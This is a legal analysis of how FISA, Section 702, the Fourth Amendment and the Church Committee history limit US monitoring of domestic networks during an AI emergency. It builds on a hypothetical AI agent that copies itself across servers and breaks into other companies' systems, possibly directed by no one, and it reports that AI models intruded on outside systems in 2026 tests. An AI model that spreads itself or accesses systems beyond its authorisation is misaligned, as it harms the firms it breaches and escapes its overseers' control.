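# Civil liberties limits on US intelligence monitoring of domestic networks in an AI emergency

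## Why domestic networks are largely closed to the intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) may intercept the communications of foreigners abroad on a huge scale, but it and the military's cyber units generally may not monitor traffic between computers inside the United States. When the government needs to see that traffic, the FBI usually does the monitoring, and it usually needs a judge's approval first. These limits come from the Constitution, statutes, presidential orders and the agencies' internal rules. Many of them took shape in the 1970s, after a Senate inquiry found that the NSA and its predecessors had been collecting Americans' telegrams for thirty years.

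An AI emergency would strain these limits. It is a fast-moving event in which an AI system, or people using one, causes or threatens serious harm and the government must act before the facts are clear. Officials may not know at first that they are dealing with an attack. Brest (2026), in *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions*, reported that during a run of connectivity failures in November 2026, an outage and an attack could look the same in the moment. AI systems run on servers, many of them in the United States, so the software, its victims and the evidence may all be in American data centres, on machines that also hold unrelated customers' data.

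Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks by itself, is running on rented servers in Virginia. It copies itself to other machines and breaks into other firms' systems. Nobody knows who owns it. A foreign state or a criminal may be directing it, a laboratory may have lost control of an experiment, or the agent may be acting on nobody's instructions. This example is hypothetical, but AI models did break into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

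### Who may look

*Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA* describes how the agencies divide their work. It contains the written answers that Rudd, who now runs both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 2026, before his confirmation. The NSA collects foreign intelligence from electronic signals and protects the government's national security systems, but it has no general authority to watch private American networks. Cyber Command fights in computer networks abroad. Rudd's understanding was that it may not conduct domestic missions, although it can help a civilian agency that asks. The FBI investigates crime and foreign spying at home, and it may monitor domestic networks with whatever court approval the law requires. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of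 Homeland Security, leads the defence of civilian federal networks and works on private ones mainly with their owners' agreement. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and advises the President, but has no separate power to search networks.

So the NSA, the agency that knows the most about foreign hackers, has to stop roughly where they enter American networks, and the hackers know this. General Joshua Rudd told the Senate in June that foreign adversaries often work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). Paul Nakasone, an earlier head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, had made the same complaint in 2021, after two large hacking campaigns. He testified that intruders could rent service from an American internet company, do their work and take everything down before a warrant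 could be issued, according to MeriTalk's report of the hearing.

Some senators were keen to grant domestic powers, but Nakasone told Congress he was not seeking new legal authorities for either of his organisations, as SC Magazine's *Should NSA monitor your networks* reported. He preferred closer work with industry, or a law obliging companies to know who their customers are. The law is also only part of the obstacle. Private firms own most American networks, and Breaking Defense's *Nakasone warns adversaries hack unseen in US* (2021) noted that they were reluctant to let government agencies monitor those networks, partly over customer privacy and legal liability. Private companies also revealed the two hacking campaigns, according to CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*. This supports Nakasone's point that the government had limited visibility,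 but it also suggests that the people who run the machines are often best placed to see an intruder.

The agencies are now reorganising for faster threats. CISA has given its staff internal guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Former NSA chief Nakasone thinks the NSA probably needs an AI-focused overhaul (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*). Neither the guidance nor his call for an overhaul gives an agency any new right to look inside a private server.

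### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government and allows warrants only on probable cause. To get a warrant, an investigator swears to facts before a judge or magistrate, who decides whether they justify the search and limits the warrant to a particular place and particular things. The amendment was written with houses and papers in mind, but since the 1960s the Supreme Court has also applied it to private conversation, whether or not anyone physically breaks in.

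In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), known as the Keith case after the trial judge, Damon Keith, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the clearest explanation of why investigators need a judge's approval. The Court reasoned that investigators should not be the only ones to decide when to use intrusive methods, because they will tend to overlook the privacy they invade. Even careful officials need approval from someone neutral, and they need it beforehand because a later review would never reach the wiretaps that led to no prosecution.

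No court has given software Fourth Amendment rights, so the agent in Virginia has none. But the person renting the server, the companies the agent has broken into, and the customers whose files share the same hardware may well have them.

Legal protection depends partly on whether the government wants content, meaning what a communication says, or metadata, meaning who sent it, to whom, when and by what route. The Constitution protects content more strongly. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. It retreated somewhat in Carpenter v. United States (2018), when it required a warrant for extended records of where a mobile phone had been. Statutes also protect some metadata. In the example, metadata would show which machines the Virginia servers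 had contacted, when, and how much data had moved. That might be enough to map the spread, but investigators would probably need content to learn what the agent had stolen or what instructions it was getting.

Intercepting content also tends to capture the communications of people other than the target. According to figures the Court cited in Keith, the average court-approved wiretap in 1970 picked up 44 people and 655 conversations, and fewer than half of the conversations were incriminating.

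Criminal investigations have a check on this sort of excess, because the accused eventually learns what the government collected and can challenge it in open court. Foreign intelligence work lacks that check. It is secret, it may run for years, and its purpose is usually to warn or prevent, so there may never be a trial. The law accepts this when the target is a foreign government. If agencies used the same methods on the population at home, people would have no way of finding out that they had been wronged, and this is the main reason for keeping the two kinds of work apart. Congress wrote part of the separation into the National Security Act of 1947, which denied the CIA law enforcement powers. It wrote nothing comparable for the NSA, which President Truman created in 1952 by a top secret directive.

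### SHAMROCK and MINARET

During the Second World War, military censors had access to all international message traffic. In August 1945 the Army wanted to keep seeing foreign governments' telegrams, so it sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for access. The Church Committee's Senate report *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes the visit. An ITT official flatly refused. Western Union agreed, unless the Attorney General ruled the scheme illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out, and its president agreed on a similar condition. RCA also joined, and all three companies took part against their lawyers' advice.

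This was Operation SHAMROCK. The executives worried about prosecution, and in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that they were safe, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year his office sought to change the law to cover the arrangement, then let the bill drop to avoid a public debate in the Senate.

The programme grew mostly because of changes in technology. At first Army personnel sorted paper tapes by hand to find the foreign messages. In the 1960s RCA and ITT moved to magnetic tape, and the NSA, which had inherited the programme, copied the tapes and sorted them electronically. It could then pick out the telegrams of any American whose name was on a list. In the last years before SHAMROCK ended in May 1975, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The agency never obtained a warrant, and so far as the committee could discover,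 the companies never asked what it did with their customers' messages.

From the early 1960s, other agencies gave the NSA the names of people whose international messages they wanted to see. The practice became systematic after October 1967, when the Army asked whether foreign governments were influencing the American peace and Black Power movements. The NSA formalised it in 1969 under the codename MINARET. About 1,200 Americans were on the civil disturbance list at some point between 1967 and 1973, some 950 of them named by the FBI. The NSA sent out roughly 2,000 reports, which it classified top secret and issued without its own name. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for, or control of, the dissenters.

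A smaller episode is perhaps closer to what might happen in an AI emergency. Around 1970 the federal drug bureau wanted to listen to calls to South America from public telephones in New York, but concluded that it could not lawfully tap the phones. It went instead to the NSA, to which the rule against the wiretap did not seem to apply. The NSA monitored the international circuits that carried the calls, and so gained access to calls from cities all over the country.

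All this traffic crossed a border. NSA policy had always forbidden intercepting wholly domestic communications, those whose sender and recipients are all in the United States, but no presidential or other executive directive explicitly did so.

### The Keith case

MINARET ended because of a bombing case. Prosecutors had charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and accused one of them of dynamiting a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Federal agents had overheard that defendant on wiretaps that the Attorney General had approved without a warrant. The government argued that the President could order such surveillance to protect the country from domestic subversion. It added that security matters were too complex for judges and that telling a court would risk leaks.

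The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a judge's prior approval to conduct surveillance of domestic groups for security reasons. No justice dissented from the judgment. The Court said that judges regularly deal with difficult matters and already handled secret warrant applications in espionage cases. It added that if a threat was too subtle for senior officials to explain to a court, there might be no probable cause.

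The ruling was narrower than is often assumed. The Court expressly did not decide what the President may do about foreign powers and their agents, inside or outside the country. It also invited Congress to write different rules for domestic security cases, with a different standard of proof, looser time limits and possibly a special court. It defined a domestic organisation as a group of US citizens with no significant connection to a foreign power. It acknowledged that the line would sometimes be hard to draw when domestic groups and foreign agents worked together, but noted that this was not such a case.

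The servers in Virginia might well be such a case. If a foreign state is running the agent, the surveillance falls under the question Keith left open. If an American criminal or laboratory is responsible, the government needs a warrant to read private communications unless a recognised exception applies. If nobody is directing the agent, it is neither a foreign power nor a group of citizens, and Keith has no category for it. Officials would not know on the first day which of these situations they were in.

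A suspicion of foreign involvement would probably not exempt the agencies from needing a warrant either. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered wiretaps on the Jewish Defense League, an American group whose activities were damaging relations with the Soviet Union. *Zweibon v. Mitchell* required a warrant, even though the government said it had needed the taps for foreign affairs reasons, because the group was neither an agent of a foreign power nor collaborating with one.

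Keith concerned wiretaps on domestic groups, but in October 1973, about sixteen months after the decision, Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that it also made the legality of the watch lists questionable. The agency dropped American names from the lists that autumn, partly on principle and partly because a criminal prosecution was threatening to expose them in open court.

### What the Church Committee found

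The public learned most of this from the Church Committee, a Senate select committee that Frank Church of Idaho chaired in 1975 and 1976. The NSA was one of several agencies involved, and the committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) gives figures for the others.

| Agency | What it did | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Kept domestic intelligence files at headquarters | Over 500,000 | Up to the inquiry |
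| CIA | Opened and photographed first-class letters | Nearly 250,000 | 1953–1973 |
| FBI | Opened and photographed first-class letters | At least 130,000 | 1940–1966 |
| CIA | Indexed people in Operation CHAOS, a domestic spying programme | About 300,000 | 1967–1973 |
| Army | Kept intelligence files on Americans | About 100,000 people | Mid-1960s to 1971 |
| FBI | Listed people to round up in a "national emergency" | At least 26,000 | At one point |

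Much of this was against the law at the time. The Church Committee found that the CIA and FBI had run twelve illegal mail-opening programmes and that the NSA's collection of Americans' telegrams had violated the Communications Act of 1934.

The committee accepted that intelligence work had prevented bombings and foreign spying, and that many of the programmes began with such aims. But it worried that the programmes regularly grew beyond them. One witness, who had coordinated a 1970 plan to expand illegal surveillance, described the drift from the "kid with a bomb" to the "kid with a picket sign", and then to the kid with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

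An executive agency had decided to end the watch lists, and no statute expressly forbade them, so the NSA could start them again whenever the executive branch told it to. The Church Committee wanted Congress to put limits into law, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

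## FISA orders and their emergency exceptions

FISA requires the government to get an order from a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) before it conducts electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. The judge hears only the government's side. Unlike a criminal wiretap, which depends on evidence of a crime, a FISA order depends mostly on who the target is. The target must be a foreign power or someone acting for one. The Act has emergency exceptions, but the main one only lets officials begin surveillance before going to the judge. They still need grounds for believing that a foreign power is involved, which they may not have in Virginia.

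Individual FISA orders are becoming more important because Section 702, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an order for each target, lapsed on 12 June 2026. Existing authorisations remain in force until they expire. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government will generally need an individual order for each target unless Congress passes a new law.

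### What counts as electronic surveillance

FISA, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, defines four kinds of electronic surveillance. The Act applies to any activity that fits at least one of them.

| Kind | What it covers | In the Virginia example |
|---|---|---|
| Known American | Acquiring the contents of wire or radio communications by intentionally targeting a particular, known US person in the country, where a criminal investigator would need a warrant | Officials know which American rents the servers and go after that person's messages |
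| Wiretap | Acquiring, inside the United States, the contents of any wire communication to or from a person in the country, without the consent of any party | A tap on a cable running into the data centre |
| Domestic radio | Intentionally acquiring the contents of radio communications whose sender and recipients are all in the country, where a criminal investigator would need a warrant | Probably irrelevant, unless the traffic uses a wireless link |
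| Other devices | Using a device in the country to gather information in some other way, where a criminal investigator would need a warrant | A program that watches what the agent does on the server itself |

A tap on a network cable in Virginia is a wiretap under this definition, whether the government is targeting an American or a foreigner. The people communicating don't need to have a reasonable expectation of privacy, as they do for the other three kinds. If a company that the agent has broken into consents to the FBI watching traffic to and from its own machines, that monitoring might not count as a wiretap. Congress added a separate exception in 2001 for the communications of computer trespassers.

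Congress also defined "contents" broadly in this part of FISA, so that the term includes some metadata, such as the identity of the parties and the fact that they communicated. A tap that recorded only which machines the Virginia servers were contacting could therefore count as electronic surveillance. An agency that wants only metadata can apply under another part of FISA, which covers devices that record the source and destination of communications.

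The definition is harder to apply to servers than to telephone lines. A message is a "wire communication" only while it is travelling over a connection provided by a common carrier, such as a telephone company, that carries traffic for the public. A file on a disk is not travelling, and a short cable between two machines in the same rack may not belong to a common carrier. Monitoring either one would probably come under the rule for other devices. The government could also apply for a physical search order under a parallel set of FISA rules. Under the U.S. Code, that application must describe the property to be searched and the information officers want to seize, reproduce or alter, and the target must still be a foreign power or its agent.

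### How the government gets an order

The U.S. Code requires a federal officer to start with an application under oath that names the target or, if the name is unknown, describes it. The officer must give facts supporting the belief that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that such a power or agent is using, or is about to use, each place where the surveillance will happen. In Virginia, that means linking the foreign power to particular servers or cables. The application also covers the information sought, the method and length of the surveillance, any earlier applications about the same people or places, and the rules for protecting Americans' information.

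Congress tightened these requirements in 2024. The applicant must now include known facts that might undermine the application and certify that the government's lawyers have been told about anything that casts doubt on its accuracy. An application that relies on a news report must identify the author and explain how investigators corroborated the story. This last rule could matter in an AI emergency, when early claims about who is responsible may come from the press or security firms' blogs.

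Next, a senior official, such as the Director of the FBI or the Secretary of Defense, certifies that the government is seeking foreign intelligence information and that this is a significant purpose of the surveillance. Foreign intelligence information includes information about attacks, sabotage and spying by foreign powers, and information about foreign powers or territories that is relevant to national defence or foreign affairs. Information about a US person qualifies only if it is necessary for protecting against those threats or for national defence or foreign affairs, and not just related to them. The official also certifies that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain the information. This might be hard to certify in Virginia if the hosting company could produce what investigators need under an ordinary warrant.

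The Attorney General or Deputy Attorney General must approve the application before it goes to the court. The head of the Justice Department's national security division can also approve it if designated by the Attorney General.

The judge then decides whether there is probable cause for both of the officer's beliefs. Under the U.S. Code, the judge may consider the target's past and current activities, but may not treat a US person as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech. The judge gives the senior official's certification much less scrutiny, rejecting it only if it is clearly erroneous, even when the target is a US person.

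The order must also direct the government to follow minimisation procedures, which limit how much private information about unconsenting US persons it collects, keeps and shares. Agencies generally may not circulate an American's identity unless readers need it to understand the intelligence. They may keep evidence of a crime and pass it to law enforcement. The rule is stricter for wholly domestic communications that the government picks up by accident. If a criminal investigator would have needed a warrant to collect them, the U.S. Code requires officials to destroy the contents as soon as they recognise them, unless the Attorney General finds that the contents indicate a threat of death or serious bodily harm, not just a threat to bank accounts or trade secrets.

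An order lasts up to 90 days if the target is a US person acting as a foreign agent, and up to a year if the target is a foreign power or a foreign agent who is not a US person. That is long enough for most emergencies, so the time limit is a smaller problem than an AI agent that keeps moving.

FISA allows an order even when nobody knows in advance which facilities the target will use. The government must then normally tell the court about each new facility within ten days of starting surveillance there, and explain why it believes the target is using it. However, the order can compel help only from the carriers, landlords, custodians and other people it specifies. Congress loosened that limit in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, but the change has expired and the earlier wording applies again. If the agent copied itself from one hosting company to another, officials might be allowed to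 follow it but have to return to the judge before compelling the second company to help.

### Starting before a judge approves

In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance immediately under four conditions set by the U.S. Code. The Attorney General must reasonably determine that the government needs the information before it could get an order with due diligence, and that the facts would justify an order. A FISA Court judge must be told when the surveillance is authorised. The government must then file a full application as soon as practicable, and within seven days. The original 1978 Act allowed only 24 hours.

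The emergency rule partly addresses Paul Nakasone's complaint that hackers could leave before anyone obtained a warrant. FISA surveillance could begin within hours of the first report from Virginia, perhaps sooner if the lawyers already had a file on the suspected operator. But the Attorney General has to apply the same foreign-power test as the judge. If the FBI knows only that a dangerous program is spreading, the emergency rule does not apply, however urgent the danger.

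Surveillance under the emergency rule must stop when the government has the information it wanted, the judge refuses the application or seven days have passed, whichever comes first. If it ends without an order, the government cannot use the material as evidence or disclose it in any court, agency or legislative proceeding. Federal officers also cannot use or disclose information about a US person in any other way without that person's consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm and the Attorney General approves.

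Suppose the Attorney General thinks a foreign intelligence service is running the agent, and the FBI taps the servers for five days. The judge then refuses the order because the evidence points to a laboratory in California. Unless lives are at risk, the FBI cannot use what it learned about the laboratory from the tap to investigate it. The FBI would also need consent from the companies the agent attacked to use information about them, though they would probably give it. It is less clear whether the FBI could keep using technical details, such as the agent's code or the addresses of infected machines, because an address that belongs to an American company might well be information "concerning" a US person.

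The judge must also ensure that any US person named in a failed application is notified of it, and may notify other Americans the surveillance affected. The government can ask to delay the notice for up to 90 days, and can then ask the judge to waive it. Twice a year, the Attorney General reports to the intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress how often officials used the emergency power and how often judges approved or refused the surveillance afterwards.

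Several narrower exceptions are less useful than they sound:

- **Foreign governments' own channels.** The Attorney General can authorise surveillance for up to a year without any court order, but the U.S. Code limits this to communications systems that only foreign powers use, and to technical intelligence from property under a foreign power's "open and exclusive control". There must also be no substantial likelihood of acquiring Americans' communications. Rented servers in a commercial data centre fail these conditions.
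- **A foreign target who arrives in the country.** If an agency is lawfully targeting a foreigner abroad and then finds that the person is in the United States, it can continue for up to 72 hours when a gap would threaten someone's life or safety. This rule would not obviously cover an operator who stays in another country and rents a server in Virginia.
- **Searching for illegal surveillance equipment.** Officials may conduct limited, untargeted surveillance to find equipment that unauthorised people are using to spy on communications. A government lawyer might try to apply this to an agent that was intercepting emails. It would still be a poor basis for following the agent, because officials may not target anyone's communications in particular and may use the results only to enforce the laws against illegal interception or to protect information from it.
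- **War.** The President, through the Attorney General, may authorise surveillance for foreign intelligence without a court order for up to fifteen days after Congress declares war.

Under the U.S. Code, the fifteen days begin only when Congress declares war, which it has not done since 1942. Neither a cyberattack nor a presidential announcement that the country is at war is enough. If an AI agent's owner were unknown, Congress would not know whom to declare war on.

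### The exclusivity rule and the penalties

Congress has made FISA and three chapters of criminal law the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance and intercepting domestic communications. The chapters cover criminal wiretaps, stored communications and devices that record metadata. Since 2008, another statute can add to this list only if it expressly authorises surveillance. On the face of the text, a law telling the President to "take all necessary measures" against a runaway AI system would therefore not be enough. But Presidents have sometimes claimed a constitutional power to act outside FISA.

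It is a crime for an official to intentionally conduct electronic surveillance without legal authority, or to intentionally use or disclose the results while knowing, or having reason to know, that the surveillance was unauthorized. Congress raised the maximum prison sentence from five years to ten in 2024. An investigator who acted under a court order or search warrant has a defence. People who were unlawfully monitored can also sue. A US person can recover at least $10,000, or $1,000 for each day of the violation if that is more, as well as punitive damages and legal costs. Companies that assist under a court order or an emergency request are immune from lawsuits over that help.

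These penalties probably make officials cautious when the facts are unclear, as Congress presumably intended. They also make the criminal wiretap law attractive. That law requires probable cause that someone is committing a listed crime, and the list includes serious computer break-ins. The FBI would not have to show whom the intruder works for. The law also has an emergency rule, but it covers only certain dangers, and investigators must apply to a judge within 48 hours. This law looks like a better fit than FISA for the first day in Virginia.

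The exclusivity rule has a gap for international communications. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978), the original Act, left the government free to gather foreign intelligence from them by methods that do not count as electronic surveillance. If a method falls outside all four definitions of electronic surveillance and the traffic crosses the border, the wiretap laws may not restrict it, which would leave only the Fourth Amendment and the executive branch's own rules as limits. It therefore matters a lot how a court would apply the definitions to an AI agent.

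### What the text settles about the agent in Virginia

Being foreign is not enough to make someone a FISA target. The Act defines seven kinds of foreign power, which include foreign governments, foreign-based political organisations and groups engaged in international terrorism, but not ordinary foreign criminals.

| Who is behind the agent | Can a FISA order target them? |
|---|---|
| A foreign government | Yes, with probable cause |
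| A US company that a foreign government secretly directs and controls | Yes, although the company is still a US person |
| A foreign criminal gang working for itself | No, unless its activities amount to international terrorism |
| A US laboratory that has lost control of an experiment | No |
| Nobody | Not unless the agent itself can be a target |

Anyone hiding an operation in Virginia might well set up an American company to rent the servers. FISA denies US-person status to a corporation that a foreign government openly acknowledges as its own, but not to one it controls secretly. Investigators could target the secretly controlled company as a foreign power, but they would still have to follow the minimisation rules for Americans.

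Suspicion of a foreign operator is not enough either. Probable cause requires specific facts, though not proof or even a better than even chance. Payments from a known intelligence officer would help, as would control servers that a foreign service had used before. Foreign-language comments in the code would be weak evidence, because anyone can write them. The address a connection comes from would also be weak evidence, because criminals can rent servers abroad and foreign spies can rent them in the United States. Officials must give their reasons for thinking that the target works for a foreign power, even if the application does not name it.

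Congress has occasionally dropped the requirement that a target be linked to a foreign power. In 2004 it expanded the definition of an agent of a foreign power to include any foreigner engaged in international terrorism, even one acting alone. This "lone wolf" clause lapsed in March 2020, except for investigations and offences already under way. A similar clause still covers foreigners involved in the international spread of weapons of mass destruction. These weapons include explosive, chemical, biological and radiological devices but not hacking tools, however destructive. In 2024 Congress added information about the international trade in opioids and other deadly drugs to the definition of foreign intelligence. Congress can therefore update FISA for new threats, but it has not added a clause for AI systems.

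### What no court has decided

No published ruling appears to address whether an AI system can itself be a FISA target. Most of the FISA Court's work is secret, so an unpublished ruling is possible.

FISA defines a "person" as any individual, group, entity, association, corporation or foreign power. The government's best argument that an AI agent qualifies would rest on "entity", a vague word that Congress did not limit to humans. If the agent were an entity that a foreign government directed and controlled, it could also count as a foreign power. This reading is possible but probably not the natural one, because the other words on the list all describe humans or organisations of humans, and courts often interpret a vague word in line with its neighbours. FISA also lets a "person" sue over illegal surveillance, so this reading would have the odd result that an AI agent nobody owned could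 in principle claim damages of $100 a day.

Most of the categories of "agent of a foreign power" that can apply to Americans require the person to act "knowingly", and no court has decided whether software can do that. A looser category for foreigners covers a person who acts on behalf of a foreign power that spies in the United States, when circumstances indicate that the person may take part in the spying. An AI agent working for a foreign intelligence service would fit that description quite well if it were a person.

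The general law of agency does not help the government much. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control, and software does not agree to anything. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law, though it also cites scholars who would treat them as "constructive agents". But FISA has its own definition, so none of this would bind a judge interpreting the Act.

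At least one judge has read that definition broadly. Two former officials of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, argued that the government should not have put them under FISA surveillance, because they had never acted for a foreign power. Judge T.S. Ellis rejected the argument in August 2006. Aftergood (2006), in *FISA Surveillance Can Target Non-Spies*, took the ruling to mean that FISA could reach Americans who unlawfully collect secret information even if they are not working for a foreign power. But this was one trial judge's decision about two people, and applying it to a program that nobody directs would be a stretch.

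In many cases the government could avoid the question of whether the agent is a person. If it had evidence that a foreign intelligence service was running the agent, it could name the service as the target and the servers as the facilities the service was using. The agent would be equipment, like a telephone. The question becomes important when nobody is directing the agent, or when whoever is directing it can't be identified.

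Scholars do not seem to have worked on this problem. Legal writing from 2025 and 2026 on AI and foreign intelligence appears to treat AI as a tool of surveillance, not a target. A 2026 article in Just Security, an online law journal, discusses how large language models increase the privacy risks of existing surveillance programmes, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* covers searches of data agencies have already collected. The closest work concerns legal responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes AI agents as actors that lack personhood and liability but can affect the world, while *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats them as subjects of law "as a practical matter". Neither description would satisfy a judge who had to find probable cause about a "person".

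A more practical idea is to make owners easier to find. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's observation that no system exists for identifying and registering AI agents. One of the two approaches they describe would tie each agent to a legally responsible human. Registration would help more with an experimental agent that a laboratory had lost control of than with a foreign spy, who would presumably not register. But the FBI might quickly learn from the registration that it was dealing with an American company and should be using the criminal law.

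The word "person" also affects whether FISA covers the traffic. The wiretap definition requires a communication to or from a person in the United States. Suppose an operator abroad rents a server in Virginia and sends it instructions. The government could argue that the operator is communicating only with a machine he controls, so there is no person at the American end. Since the traffic crosses the border, it might then fall into the gap in the exclusivity rule. A judge might answer that the hosting company is a person in the United States and that the message went to its equipment. Both readings are plausible, and the government's reading would allow much monitoring inside American data centres without a FISA order.

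Traffic between two copies of the agent inside the country is a little easier to monitor lawfully. But even if neither copy is a person, the criminal wiretap law covers electronic transfers of almost any kind of data, so officials would probably still need a court order or an exception to that law.

The agent's traffic may also be full of other people's information. Suppose the copy in Virginia sends stolen hospital records to a copy in Ohio. The hospital is neither the sender nor the recipient, so it is unclear whether the government would be intercepting the hospital's communications. Under a FISA order, minimisation would still protect the patients who are US persons, because it covers information about them whoever sent it. The duty to destroy wholly domestic communications picked up by accident is harder to apply, because the FBI would have to work out where the sender was. If the sender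 is the machine in Virginia, the FBI must destroy the records unless they indicate a threat to someone's life or safety. If the sender is an operator in another country, the communication is not wholly domestic and that duty does not apply.

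## Section 702 and access to data centres

Section 702 lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without showing a judge that each target works for a foreign power. Officials must reasonably believe that the target is a foreigner outside the United States, but the company and its machines can be inside the country. If someone abroad is running the AI agent, Section 702 could give the government access to the traffic faster than an individual FISA order would. It is much less useful when nobody knows who the operator is.

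Collection continues under the old rules until March 2027 despite the lapse in June, because the FISA Court approved the programme in March 2026 for another year.

### How the programme works

Congress created Section 702 in 2008 to replace a temporary 2007 law. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send certifications to the FISA Court describing the kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect. There are currently four, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB)'s *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). They cover foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. None is specifically about hacking or AI, although cybersecurity targets can fall under any of them. PCLOB is a federal body that reviews counterterrorism surveillance.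 Its staff wrote the report, and the board has not voted on it.

Each certification comes with rules for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting Americans' information. The judge checks that these rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and hears from an independent lawyer who can argue against the government. The court can demand changes, and often has, but it does not rule on individual targets.

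Once the court approves, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can issue directives that compel providers to help. Analysts then choose targets and "selectors", such as the email addresses or telephone numbers the targets use. An analyst needs reasons to expect that the target has, will receive or will communicate foreign intelligence in a certified category. The agency must also assess that every known user of the selector is a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025.

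Only the NSA and the FBI collect the data. They can give a selector to a company such as an email service, which hands over the target's messages. The NSA also collects from the internet backbone, the high-capacity cables that carry traffic between networks. The companies that run the cables have to help it pick out communications to or from a selector.

The data goes into government databases, where the NSA may generally keep unevaluated material for up to five years. Analysts at the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center can search parts of it. The FBI's share covered only about 3% of targets in 2025, because the bureau may normally load raw data only on targets relevant to its own open, full national security investigations. Its Director can waive that restriction in an emergency if he notifies congressional leaders and the intelligence committees within three business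 days. The waiver could matter in Virginia, where the FBI might want NSA data on a foreign hacker it had never investigated.

### What the law forbids

Section 702 prohibits the agencies from intentionally:

- targeting anyone they know to be in the United States;
- targeting a US person anywhere in the world;
- targeting a foreigner abroad as a pretext for getting at a particular person in the United States, which lawyers call reverse targeting;
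- acquiring a communication when they know at the time that the sender and all the intended recipients are in the United States;
- acquiring messages that refer to a target but are not to or from one.

All collection must also comply with the Fourth Amendment. The bans do not prevent incidental collection, which happens when an American communicates with a lawful target.

The words "intentionally" and "know" leave room for a lot of accidental domestic collection. In October 2011, FISA Court Judge John Bates ruled on the NSA's acquisition of bundles of messages from the internet backbone. The agency was collecting whole bundles, such as the contents of an inbox on a web page, even if only one message matched a selector. The NSA reviewed a sample of about 50,000 internet transactions by hand. From the results, Bates concluded that it could be collecting as many as 56,000 wholly domestic communications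 a year, out of more than 250 million internet communications acquired under Section 702.

Bates held that the NSA was not breaking the ban on intentionally collecting domestic messages, because its equipment could not identify a particular message as domestic at the moment of collection. But he found that the agency's rules for handling this material violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The NSA tightened the rules, and the court approved them the following month.

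An AI agent could make this problem worse by routing traffic through rented machines in several countries, so that a message from Virginia to Ohio appeared to come from abroad. The NSA would not violate the ban if it honestly mistook the message for a foreign one. But it would still need a foreign target, and confusion about the route is not a reason to believe that the person behind the server is a foreigner overseas.

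The final ban, added later, covers "about" collection, in which the NSA acquired messages between other people if they mentioned a target's selector. The NSA stopped this in 2017. Congress prohibited it in 2018 but left the government a way to restart it, then removed that option in 2024. PCLOB staff reported that the practice had not resumed.

Officials would probably miss "abouts" collection in an AI emergency, because scanning the internet backbone for a fragment of the agent's code would be an obvious way to map its spread. A government lawyer might argue that the ban on such collection does not apply, since a piece of code is not a "reference" to anybody. But the NSA would still have to target a foreigner abroad, and it could not use Section 702 simply to collect all traffic that looked dangerous.

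### Which companies have to help

Section 702 applies to "electronic communication service providers". Under the definition in force until 2024, these included telephone carriers, email and messaging companies, companies that offered computer storage or processing to the public, and any other communication service provider with access to communications in transit or in storage. A company renting out cloud servers probably fitted this definition easily, but it was less clear whether it covered a company that supplied only the building, power and network connections for other people's machines.

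In 2022 the FISA Court ruled that a company that had received a directive was not a covered provider. The government appealed, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review upheld the decision in 2023. The company's business is redacted in the published rulings, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that the dispute concerned data centres for cloud computing.

Congress responded in April 2024 by adding "any other service provider" with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. A company with access to such equipment no longer had to be in the communications business to be covered. Congress exempted homes, hotels and other public accommodation, community facilities and places that serve food, but not data centres, office landlords or computer repair firms.

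Critics thought this went much too far. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter surveillance laws, testified in January 2026 that it let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. Data centres also raise a technical concern, because a company that only houses the machines may be unable to pick out one customer's messages. It might have to give the NSA access to a cable carrying many customers' traffic and trust the agency to take only what it is entitled to.

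The Justice Department promised Congress in 2024 that it would use the new category only for technology companies providing the type of service at issue in the 2022 ruling. It also promised to report to Congress every six months on its use of the definition. PCLOB staff wrote in 2026 that the department had told them it was keeping its word. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, accepted this assurance and pointed out that critics had expected the government to burden "Mom-and-Pop" companies.

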